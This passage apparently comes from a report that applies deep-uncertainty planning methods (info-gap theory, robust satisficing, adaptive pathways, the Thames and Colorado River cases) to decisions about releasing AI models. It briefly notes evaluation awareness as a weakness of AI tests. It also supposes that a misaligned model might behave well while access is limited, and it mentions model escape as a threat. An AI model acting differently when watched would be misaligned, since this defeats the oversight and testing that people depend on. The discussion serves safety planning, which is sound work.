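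Maximin did badly in Adelaide because many of the options had zero reliability in their worst future, so it ranked them as equal and could not help anyone choose between them. The same could happen with AI if people believe that every option, including holding back, could end in human extinction, because all the worst cases would then be equally bad.

The high percentages also need care, because two measures can agree on 95% of pairs and still rank different options first, and a company acts only on the top choice. The percentages also come from options that remained after a search had discarded the weak ones, not from random proposals.

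Earlier comparisons had mixed results. According to McPhail and colleagues, Lempert and a co-author found in 2007 that expected value, a precautionary rule and a regret measure led to similar conclusions. In 2016, two members of McPhail's team, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti, compared five classic rules using Lake Como as a test case. They found that analysts can underestimate how well the system will perform if they choose a measure that does not match the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

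McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. A city must not run out of water, so planners can treat adequate supply as a standard and use satisficing. If they worry about paying for a plant nobody will need, regret suits them better. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight they should give to bad futures. A release decision involves all of these concerns, because the company wants to avoid a catastrophe without needlessly withholding a useful model.

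### How wrong can the best guess be?

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, starts from a best guess and measures how far wrong it can be before a plan fails. Let *ũ* be the best guess of some uncertain quantity, *R*(*a*, *u*) the reward from option *a* if the true value is *u*, and *c* the smallest acceptable reward. The robustness of the option is

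*α̂*(*a*) = the largest *α* such that *R*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *c* for every *u* within *α* of *ũ*

The decision-maker chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

In the release example, the uncertain quantity is the chance of irreversible harm, with a best guess of 1%. The chance of recallable harm stays at 4%, and the reward is the expected payoff. The next table gives the highest chance of irreversible harm at which each option still meets the requirement. An option's robustness is this chance minus the 1% best guess.

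| Expected payoff required | Release | Staged release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.5% | 4% | Never meets it |
| 20 | 23% | 27.5% | Never meets it |
| −10 | 42% | 63% | Always meets it |

A company that needs 40 should release, one that needs 20 should stage the release, and one that only needs to avoid losing more than 10 should hold back. Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012). He argues that people choosing between a familiar technology and a promising but uncertain one should first ask what they need, and stay with the familiar one if it reliably provides that.

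Sniedovich has two objections. Ben-Haim had presented info-gap as radically different from every existing theory of decision under uncertainty, and Sniedovich proved that it is a form of maximin. The proof imagines a game against nature. The player names an option and a distance *α*, and nature then picks the worst value of *u* within that distance of the best guess. The player scores *α* if the reward is still acceptable and zero if it is not:

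max over *a* and *α* of [ min over *u* within *α* of *ũ* of *α* × *I*(*a*, *u*) ]

Here *I*(*a*, *u*) is 1 if *R*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *c* and 0 otherwise. If the player names a distance that contains a failure, nature chooses that failure and the score is zero. The player's best choice is the largest distance that contains no failure, which is the robustness *α̂*.

His other objection is more damaging in practice. Info-gap defines a plan's robustness as the distance from the best guess to the nearest failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. Suppose an uncertain quantity could lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and the best guess is 10. Plan A fails only between 14 and 16. Plan B works up to 20 and fails at every higher value. Plan B therefore ranks higher, with a robustness of 10 against 4, although Plan A works over more than 99% of the range. That ranking is sensible if the best guess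 is nearly right, but under severe uncertainty the guess may be badly wrong. Sniedovich concludes that the method does not address the difficulty it is meant to solve. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* he identifies this robustness with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how large a disturbance a system can take.

Ben-Haim had denied that info-gap was a maximin method because the error could grow without limit, leaving no worst case. Sniedovich's proof answers this objection by using the worst case within a given distance of the starting guess. Ben-Haim's wider defence is that people have to act on the models they have, which may be "grievously wrong", including any probabilities in them. Someone who picks the option with the best predicted outcome has no protection against such errors. In slides published by Technion (2017), he asks whether choosing this way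 under severe uncertainty is irresponsible. Knowing how much error a plan can tolerate is useful even when the starting guess is poor, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee across the whole range of possible errors.

Ben-Haim also argues that robust choices are often good bets. He cites evidence that foraging animals and financial traders use such strategies where competition would eliminate those who bet badly. But animals and traders make many small bets and usually survive a loss, so this evidence only weakly supports using the method for a decision that could go irreversibly wrong the first time.

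Other researchers have mostly accepted the objection about the search. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because it tests robustness only near an expected future. They add that it assumes the uncertainty about every factor grows at the same rate. Keith Hayes and three co-authors reviewed the method for ecologists in 2013. Sniedovich quotes them in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) as asking future users to explain why it should work in their case, not just claim that it handles severe uncertainty.

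The release example would pass that test. Every option's expected payoff falls steadily as the chance of irreversible harm rises, so an option that fails at a low chance also fails at any higher one. Moving the best guess from 1% to 3% would not reorder the options in any row of the table. The method is less suitable for loss of control, where experts have no well-founded guess to start from and several uncertain factors may interact.

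### Is robust satisficing a rule of its own?

RDM's developers often recommend robust satisficing: choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures or reasonable probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a separate rule and whether anyone has good reason to prefer it to maximizing expected value.

They find that robust satisficing differs from Simon's satisficing, in which a person examines options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, because robust satisficing compares all the options at once. It also differs from what they call robust optimising, which picks the option that ranks first under the largest share of the reasonable probabilities. Robust satisficing picks the option that does well enough under the largest share. Wanting a robust plan is therefore not by itself a reason to settle for "good enough".

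Mogensen and Thorstad look to the theory of voting for a reason to prefer robust satisficing to robust optimising, treating each reasonable set of probabilities as a voter. Robust optimising resembles an ordinary election, where each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each voter approves every acceptable candidate. Suppose staged release is best according to 60% of the voters and full release according to 40%. If the company lists two slightly different schedules for staged release, they may each get 30%, and full release wins. Under approval voting, most voters who accept one schedule will accept the other, so the split does not hurt staged release. Their example is climate policy, but a release plan has even more possible schedules.

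This supports robust satisficing over one rival. But they concede that some other voting method might do better than both without needing a standard of "good enough", and they consider this the greatest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

The worry about using expected value is that an option can be best under the company's preferred probabilities but disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher John Broome has nonetheless argued that in climate policy we should make the best estimates we can and "stick with expected value theory".

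Broome's side has a strong objection to counting futures. The count depends on which futures the analyst lists, as in the invented case of the attackers, and weighting them equally amounts to treating them as equally likely. Suppose one plan succeeds in two futures out of three and another succeeds only in the third. If an analyst splits that third future into three variants, the second plan succeeds in three futures out of five and overtakes the first. An expected-value analyst at least has to state how likely each future is.

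Counting sets of probabilities instead of futures raises a similar problem, which Savage noticed. If the company is 50% confident in the optimist and 50% in the pessimist, it thinks there is a 15.5% chance of irreversible harm. So it has a single probability, and could use it to maximise expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible way out. Weights on a collection of opinions are probabilities only if exactly one of the opinions is correct. Some philosophers hold that poor evidence justifies no exact probability, in which case none of the opinions is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is. RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

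A good record can justify trusting a rule of thumb, but the full results of long-term policies chosen with RDM are not yet known. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the case for robust satisficing has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable, and they draw no firm conclusion.

A company can test such intuitions by working out which probabilities would justify its choice. Given a 4% chance of recallable harm, holding the model back maximises expected value only if the chance of irreversible harm is above 54%. If nobody at the company believes the chance is that high, either the company is being too cautious or −100 understates the harm, and either is worth finding out before the decision.

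The company could also combine the rules. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing could serve as a minimum requirement, with another rule choosing among the options that pass. If no option may score below −40 in any future, staged release and holding back pass, but full release does not. Staged release then has the higher expected value, at 42.5 compared with −0.1 for holding back. This approach protects against the worst losses on the list without giving up all the benefits. The company still has to justify the limit, because at −39 only holding back would pass.

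All these rules also depend on how the possibilities are divided into columns. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply that divided future climates into two groups, those in which the existing reservoirs could meet demand with 95% reliability and those in which they could not. Scientists can estimate the chance of two broad groups more credibly than that of hundreds of detailed climates, but each broad group mixes mild and severe outcomes. In the release table, "harmful and irreversible" could cover anything from a permanent leak of private records to human extinction, all with the same payoff of −100.

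The release table has no column for a threat that nobody has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument that robust satisficing might still help, because an option that does acceptably in every known future may be more likely to avoid disaster in an unknown one, though they are not sure they would endorse it. The argument would favour holding the model back, which loses little in any of the table's three futures. But an unlisted danger could also come from a model the company keeps and uses internally.

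## Can a plan that changes with the evidence replace a forecast?

A decision rule picks one option from a table filled in at a single point in time. Many decisions can instead be made in steps, in which case a planner may only need to know enough to take the first step, provided that evidence about the next one arrives in time. An adaptive plan specifies in advance which signals to watch and which action each signal should trigger.

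### Assumptions and signposts

In the late 1980s the US Army was planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, mainly by extending current trends. Trends are a poor guide to very uncertain futures, and the Cold War was about to end. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative that RAND developed for the Army over four years, in which planners start from an existing plan and try to make it less fragile.

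The planners first list the assumptions behind the plan and identify the important ones, which are those that would require a significant change to the plan if they were false. They then look for plausible events that could break each important assumption within the planning period. For every vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show it weakening. In the last two steps, they identify shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. To find hedging actions, they imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what they could do now to prepare.

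In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar gives the example of driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. He also describes how planners overlook assumptions they never wrote down. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The man was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

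An AI developer could apply the same steps to a release. Suppose its plan assumes that filters against weapons-related requests run on every platform. The number of requests blocked on each platform per day would be a useful signpost, since no blocks among thousands of users would suggest a broken filter. As a shaping action, staff could send each new platform a request the filter should block before opening it to users. As a hedge, they could keep separate logs so they could search old conversations if the filter failed. A daily count might have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days instead of eleven months.

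Dewar and his colleagues warned that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Many AI tests do not clearly meet that standard because of evaluation awareness.

Dewar admits that the method cannot find every way a plan might fail and that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented. The evidence for the method is mostly that planners have found it useful.

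### Tipping points and pathways

Assumption-Based Planning helps planners notice that a plan is failing, but gives less guidance on how to order the steps that follow. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two methods to address this. The first, adaptive policymaking, attaches prepared responses to signposts. In an application to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport that Helgeson describes, a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions might trigger higher landing fees for the dirtiest planes. The second, adaptation pathways, arranges possible actions in sequence and shows where planners could switch between them.

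*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) centres on the adaptation tipping point, where changing conditions stop an action from meeting its objectives. For example, a sea wall might be adequate until the water has risen 60 cm. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on that limit. Planners draw each action as a line on a kind of metro map. The line ends at the action's tipping point, and interchanges show which other actions are still available. Planners can lose some of these options early, for example if someone builds houses on the only site for a new barrier.

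The trigger for switching has to come before the tipping point, because the next action takes time to carry out. If *t* is the level at which the current action fails, *r* the rate at which conditions are changing and *L* the time needed to put the next action in place, planners must start at or before level

*d* = *t* − *rL*

Suppose that wall takes 30 years to replace. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, work must begin when the water has risen 45 cm. At 10 mm a year, it must begin at 30 cm. So the planners still need to forecast the rise over the next 30 years, but not the sea level in 2100.

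### Protecting London to 2100

The Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984, is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. It protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. In 2002 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, began a six-year study of how to maintain that protection as the sea rises. The study cost about £16 million and led to the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012.

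The planners had no credible probabilities for extreme water levels, partly because climate models left out important ways that ice sheets lose ice. They took a rise of 90 cm by 2100 as their central case. For the worst case, experts first combined the largest plausible contributions from every known source, which gave 4.2 metres. Further research reduced this estimate to 2.7 metres.

They then drew four main pathways. The first keeps the existing barrier for as long as possible:

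| Approximate rise in water level | Action on the first pathway |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position, and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise defences downstream |

This pathway could handle a rise of about 2.3 metres. The others use land that can store flood water, a new barrier or, in the most extreme case, a barrage that permanently shuts out the tide.

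The pathways do not diverge until the water has risen more than 50 cm, and planners could still switch cheaply after that. In the central case, building a new barrier further downstream ranked slightly above improving the old one. The worst case changed the ranking of the long-term options, but the immediate work was still to maintain and improve the existing defences, so the agency could start before anyone knew which projection was right.

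However, delaying a choice can mean reserving land for options that may never be used. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, and the agency says it will need rights to the land for all of them until it chooses one. Its two areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 and 7 square kilometres, in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

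### What the ten-year review changed

The agency monitors ten indicators. Some are physical, such as sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, erosion and habitat. Others cover the condition of the defences, the operation of the barrier, the people and property at risk, the value of the riverside, and public attitudes to flooding. Staff check them every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

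The first full review began with the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The number of people in the area had grown by 14% to 1.42 million. Of the fixed defences, 97.5% met their target condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier. In April 2023 the agency published new deadlines, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains:

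| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First upgrade of defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First upgrade of defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of a long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved because there is a limit to how often staff can close the barrier. They close it when a tide would otherwise overflow the walls upstream, so a higher sea means more closures. Above an average of about 50 closures a year, they would have too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let them leave the barrier open more often.

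Yet the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, because they vary so much with tides and weather. Only three years had more than ten closures, with 24, 20 and 50. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the simulation the agency used instead, which generates many possible futures from sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and errors in tide forecasts. The results, which included peaks in closures caused by tidal cycles, led the agency to bring the deadline forward by 15 years. It acted on a projection because the count of closures would have shown the problem too late.

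The date for choosing a barrier moved earlier for another reason. The barrier is still due to be completed in 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 for planning, approval and construction. A plan can therefore be wrong about how fast an organisation can respond, as well as about the danger.

The review also found that four options now have very similar balances of costs and benefits, whereas the 2012 plan favoured two, upgrading the old barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. An early commitment could have ruled out an option that turned out to be about as good. Nobody yet knows how well the plan will protect London, because most of the major construction is still to come.

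### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands adopted the same approach nationally. In 2014 its government sent parliament a proposal with 14 pathways for flood protection and fresh water, planned to 2100. Parliament accepted it, with a budget of €17 billion to 2028. A Signal Group of research institutes watches for developments that might require a change to the plan.

In *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017) drew on their own work on the Dutch and Thames plans. They found that pathways helped politicians approve long-term plans and keep options open. In a survey, people who had built the Dutch strategies gave their highest score, 4.6 out of 5, to the way pathways brought long-term aims into short-term decisions. A formal evaluation in 2016 found it too early to judge what flexibility had added once construction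 began.

The approach seems to work best for gradual trends such as sea-level rise. For fresh water, officials had to put the search for tipping points on hold because their policy goals were too vague to determine when a measure would have failed. On the coast they didn't need tipping points, because they protect beaches by adding sand and can change the amount every year. Trends are harder to detect in rivers, where peak flows vary so much that, even with rapid climate change, it could take 30 to 40 years of measurements to find one with statistical confidence. Researchers are therefore looking for a signal that appears sooner, such as lower summer flows in the Rhine.

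### Detecting, deciding and acting in time

These cases suggest a condition for relying on an adaptive plan:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from first signal to irreversible harm

London seems to meet this condition for the barrier. The agency reported faster sea-level rise in 2021 and expects the barrier to become inadequate in 2070, 49 years later. Suppose new evidence takes up to ten years to reach an updated plan, and choosing and building a replacement takes 30 more. The total is 40 years, which leaves nine to spare. If the barrier became inadequate in 2055, the agency would have only 34 years, and a replacement would come too late, though stopgap measures might provide some extra time.

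An AI company can act much faster than the builders of a flood barrier, but it may also have much less warning. In an invented example, attackers need 90 days to carry out a serious attack with a model's help. The company notices suspicious requests after 20 days, takes ten days to decide what to do and needs one day to block the accounts and tighten its filters. That adds up to 31 days, well under 90. If the company took 80 days to notice, the total would be 91 days and the attack would come first. Construction takes most of the time for a flood barrier, but for a model the company hosts, detection may matter most. If a cyberattack took only hours, a ten-day decision would also be too slow.

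A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can keep a copy. Other responses may still be possible, such as fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they depend on other people and take time. A developer that wants to learn from use should therefore host the model for some months before publishing it. Hosting would still miss some dangers, because people with the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

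Any plan to restrict a model later depends on the assumption that nobody else has a copy. Theft of the weights would break that assumption just as publication would, so protecting them is a shaping action that the rest of the plan relies on.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are triggers of this kind, and the formula for the decision point shows how early they should come. If a measure of capability rises by ten points a year, a company that needs six months to prepare safeguards must start when the measure is five points below the dangerous level. If the rate of progress doubles, it must start ten points below. A company whose research is accelerating, as Anthropic's seems to be, therefore needs to lower its triggers or respond faster, even if the dangerous level stays the same.

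Most of these triggers rely on the company's tests of its own models. A developer can examine its users' conversations, but someone who divides a project between two companies' models may look harmless to both. Security firms, hospitals, insurers and suppliers of synthetic DNA might see signs that neither company could. The Dutch Signal Group is a rough precedent for an outside body that collects such evidence. Such a body would need access to confidential incident reports and a duty to publish warnings.

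Responses are often unsettled too. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November 2026 while still working out how to respond. London has not chosen its barrier either, but the agency has a list of options, a date for choosing and specified wall heights. When projections change, it moves the deadlines and keeps the heights the same. A developer could similarly promise to limit a model to vetted users within a week of a given signal appearing, while it investigated. This would be easier to honour than a promise to stop all development, and it would put less pressure on staff to deny that the signal had appeared.

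The indicator also has to keep working as models improve. Unlike a tide gauge, which can record any plausible rise, a benchmark has a maximum score of 100%. Once a model passes nearly every quick biology test, a more dangerous successor may get the same score. Developers can write harder tests, but models will eventually pass nearly all of those too. Developers could also track measures with no upper limit, such as how long a task a model can complete or how much money an attacker would need to get the same help elsewhere. Laboratory trials and records of real incidents give more information about harm, but they arrive later. The Thames closures suggest combining a slow, reliable measure with a simulation that gives earlier warning, and checking one against the other.

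### Staged release as a source of evidence

Some evidence comes only from use, because ordinary users bring tasks that testers did not think of. A staged release lets a developer collect that evidence before everyone has access.

The size of each step matters. As with any run of clean trials, *n* sessions without a serious failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Suppose the next stage has *k* times as many sessions. At that rate, the expected number of failures would be

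(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

A tenfold expansion could therefore bring up to about 30 failures, and a doubling up to about six, regardless of how many sessions came before. The developer should expand tenfold only if it could tolerate and correct about 30 failures of that kind. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a clean record alone would not justify even a doubling.

The calculation also holds only if later users resemble earlier ones. Vetted companies' use of a model can show how often it makes dangerous mistakes in ordinary work, but those companies are unlikely to try to build a weapon with it. The developer can partly make up for this by hiring people to try to misuse the model before opening access to everyone.

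### When the first signal is the harm

Staging helps less if nothing goes visibly wrong until it is too late. The invented release table in the previous section gave irreversible harm a payoff of −100 under full release, −40 under staged release and −5 if the company held the model back. Suppose that staging helps in that future only when the company notices the danger in time, and that it then does as well as if it had held the model back. If *q* is the chance of noticing in time, the payoff is

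−100(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = −100 + 95*q*

The −40 in the table therefore implies a *q* of about 63%. For the pessimist, who put the chance of irreversible harm at 30%, staged release scored 15.4 and full release scored 4.0. If the company had no chance of noticing, staged release would score −2.6, the worst of the three options, because it would give up some of the benefits of full release without preventing the worst outcome. For the pessimist, staged release beats full release only if *q* is above about 23%. This calculation assumes that limiting the release does not in itself make the worst outcome less likely. That assumption is harsh for misuse, because fewer users also means fewer attackers, but it fits better where one copy can do the damage, as when a model escapes or someone steals it.

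Several of the hardest threats could have a low *q*. A misaligned model might behave well while access is limited. A group making a pathogen might reveal nothing until people fall ill. A model used internally could cause a loss of control before any release. For such threats, a developer has to put safeguards in place based on an argument or a forecast, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for biology in 2025.

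Gradual disempowerment looks more promising because it is a slow trend, like sea-level rise. Governments could track how many decisions institutions hand to AI and how often people overrule it. But there is no agreed level at which these measures should trigger action. The time needed to act may also grow as the trend continues, because the institutions that would have to respond are losing their ability to do so. A rising sea, by contrast, does not reduce the Environment Agency's power to raise a wall.

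## Where has planning for robustness disappointed?

Planners on the Colorado River have used deep-uncertainty methods since 2012, and in that time the river's two largest reservoirs have fallen to record lows. The trouble began in 1922, when seven states divided the river based on too few years of measurements.

### A river divided in wet years

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland in the United States and Mexico. The Compact of 1922 allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year each to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot, the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep, can supply two or three American households for a year. In 1944 the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million.

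The negotiators of the 1922 Colorado River Compact relied on about two decades of flow measurements. Tree rings later showed that those decades were among the wettest in centuries. *Science Be Dammed* (2019), by Eric Kuhn and John Fleck, argues that evidence of a smaller river was available before Congress approved the Compact in 1928, but that people who wanted dams and farms preferred the higher figures.

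A long drought began in 2000. In 2007 the federal government adopted guidelines that linked cuts in water deliveries to the Lower Basin to the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. The largest cut for the Lower Basin's three states was 500,000 acre-feet a year, about 7% of their share. Planners had tested the guidelines mainly against flows recorded since 1906, so their simulated droughts could hardly be worse than those of the past century.

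### What the 2012 study found

In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, began a study of the river's next 50 years, and RAND used RDM for the analysis. The study tested the existing rules in 23,508 futures to 2060. These futures combined river flows based on historical records, tree rings and climate models with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations. For the Lower Basin, a future counted as a failure if Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet above sea level.

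Scenario discovery found that the Lower Basin was likely to be in trouble if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also had an eight-year period averaging less than 13 million. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

The analysts then tested four sets of remedies as adaptive plans. Each year, a simulated manager checked the two reservoirs and the last five years of flow, and started the next project on a list if they had fallen too low. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reported that saving water in cities and on farms, and desalinating groundwater, worked consistently. In futures where the river was shrinking, the two sets that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year.

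None of the four sets of remedies worked in every future. In a 2015 follow-up, Evan Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline in flow was around 30%, the remedies would probably not be enough. The basin would then need larger changes, such as water pricing and markets.

### Shortage

The ten years from 2012 to 2021 were the driest on record, averaging 11.8 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). In August 2021 the bureau declared the first official shortage on the river, which cut Arizona's supply for the following year by 18%. In June 2022 it asked the states to find savings of 2 to 4 million acre-feet within a year, and they missed its deadline. In 2023 the Lower Basin states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money.

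The river kept shrinking. In a letter to the bureau, six specialists, including Kuhn and Fleck, calculated that its flow averaged 10.8 million acre-feet a year from 2020 to 2025 (Castle, Fleck and colleagues, 2026). Full deliveries to the Lower Basin and Mexico would take 9 million of that, and evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead about 1.3 million more. That would leave 0.5 million for the Upper Basin, which uses more than 4 million. Smaller tributaries downstream make up some of the difference, but the gap is still several times the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines.

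The following winter brought the lowest snowpack on record. By August 2026 Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other large reservoir, together held 12.5 million acre-feet. That was about a quarter of their capacity and the least since Powell began filling in 1963. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) concluded that the 2007 guidelines "were not robust enough".

### Rules for after 2026

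Those guidelines expired in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used deep-uncertainty methods to compare possible replacements. Analysts usually measure the percentage of simulations in which a reservoir falls too low, but the bureau explained that this figure depends heavily on the river flows they assume. If they assume too wet a river, officials can miss a real danger. The bureau instead tested each option in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. It ranked the options by how often they met a standard and searched for the droughts that would make them fail.

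This produced a useful warning that one option would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet, the minimum set to protect the dam's equipment, in any ten-year drought when the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record had averaged 11.8 million. Planners could therefore see that the option would have failed in the recent past, without estimating the probability of a future drought.

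Castle and colleagues praised this approach but thought the options were inadequate. They quoted the bureau's coordinator, who told a public meeting that "in critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance". Half the years since 2000 had been dry or critically dry by the bureau's definitions. Castle and colleagues urged the bureau to design at least one option that would work in such conditions, even if the states would not agree to it.

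In its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the bureau replied in effect that this might be impossible, because in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts "may not be enough to stabilize storage". But it added a stronger option, which the Interior Department adopted on August 21. That option allows the Lower Basin states' water to be cut by up to 3 million acre-feet a year, more than twice the limit in the option designed to need no new agreements.

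The new framework lasts ten years, with detailed rules for about two years at a time. It is less definite than the adaptive plans in the previous section. For example, it allows annual releases from Lake Powell of between 5 and 12 million acre-feet. If the lake is expected to fall below 3,500 feet, officials must consult about what else to do. The department says it needs this flexibility because conditions are changing quickly and the states may still reach a deal.

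Nevada sued within days over the first set of rules, which required cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for two years (KSL, *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan*). Arizona joined the lawsuit in October, arguing that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*). Later that month the Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's largest cities, asked to join too. The project was still negotiating with California and Nevada over a deal to last through 2028, according to Edwards (2026) in *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*.

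### Was the analysis wrong?

The 2012 analysis was right about the main danger, as the drought it warned of came and the reservoirs declined. But simply comparing the river's flow with the water promised from it would have given much the same warning, and critics of the Compact had been making that comparison for decades. RDM added a clearer account of how severe a drought the system could withstand, which remedies would help, and what they would cost.

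People acted on only part of the Colorado River study. The states and the federal government adopted drought plans and paid for conservation, but these measures were too small. In the simulation, one manager could start the next project as soon as the reservoirs fell. In reality, seven states, 30 tribes, Mexico and the federal government share that power, and none of them had to act when the study's warning signs appeared. The study served as what Groves and colleagues had called "a strong technical foundation for future discussions".

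Robust decision making (RDM) is supposed to help people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. This works when they disagree because their forecasts differ. The states that share the Colorado River mostly accept that it is shrinking but disagree about who should lose water, so testing plans against more futures would not have settled the dispute.

Supporters can still argue that the analysis has improved the debate. Audubon (2026), the bird conservation group, joined other organisations in calling the bureau's draft "an important step forward", because it dropped the assumption that the river would soon recover and showed that repeated emergency measures were not a long-term strategy. Things might also have been worse without the 2012 study. But after fourteen years of these methods, the reservoirs are at record lows and the parties are in court, so the case is weak evidence that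 robust planning secures a water supply.

### Planning for capabilities instead of wars

The US military tried a different form of robust planning. From 1993 the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, in practice against Iraq and North Korea. Paul K. Davis, a RAND analyst, objected that an official scenario fixes too many details, such as how much warning there will be, which allies will help and how the enemy will attack. Forces that do well in that scenario may do badly if one detail changes.

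Davis recommended testing forces across many variations of each kind of mission. For example, analysts studying how to stop an invading armoured column would vary the warning time, the column's speed and the effectiveness of long-range weapons, then look for the combinations in which the defence failed. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002), he defined the approach as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within "an economic framework that necessitates choice".

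The Pentagon adopted the name in its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a report to Congress on strategy and forces. It promised to concentrate on how an enemy might fight instead of on who the enemy would be or where a war would happen. This had obvious appeal weeks after the September 11 attacks, which resembled neither of the two wars the Pentagon had planned for.

Critics thought planning for robustness made choosing harder. In *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006), the defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons argued that planners who refuse to say which futures are more likely lose their basis for setting priorities. Leaders then fall back on what they already believed, and they can justify almost any weapon because it would be useful in some imaginable war.

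In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found shortcomings in the system the Pentagon had set up to identify the capabilities its forces needed. The system was supposed to reflect the needs of the forces as a whole, but the individual services had sponsored almost 70% of the proposals. Officials approved the vast majority of proposals without accounting for the money or technology needed to carry them out.

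Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning excludes any process that ignores money. That is a fair defence of his method, but it also shows how easily an organisation can adopt the appealing part of a method without the discipline. Defence budgets were rising steeply, so the Pentagon had little pressure to choose. Its 2018 strategy again prioritised particular opponents, China and Russia.

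### Do these methods improve outcomes?

No study appears to have compared the real outcomes of plans made using deep-uncertainty methods with those of plans made in ordinary ways. Most published work describes the methods, applies them to a simulated problem, or reports what participants thought.

Reviews of robust planning methods, including one by Schlumberger and colleagues, find that take-up has mostly been limited. In *Barriers and opportunities for robust decision making approaches*, Bhave, Conway and colleagues (2016) found few applications in developing countries, where the need to adapt to climate change is often greatest. Even on the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation took until 2026 to use the methods in a basin-wide decision that covered many effects of managing the river, including those on electricity and fish.

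There is some experimental evidence that the way these methods present options changes what people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery. Some saw how the options performed in separate scenarios, while others saw a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios more often chose policies that did well across the whole range. The experiment doesn't show that a real fishery would have done better, because the fishery was hypothetical and the experimenters supplied the range of futures.

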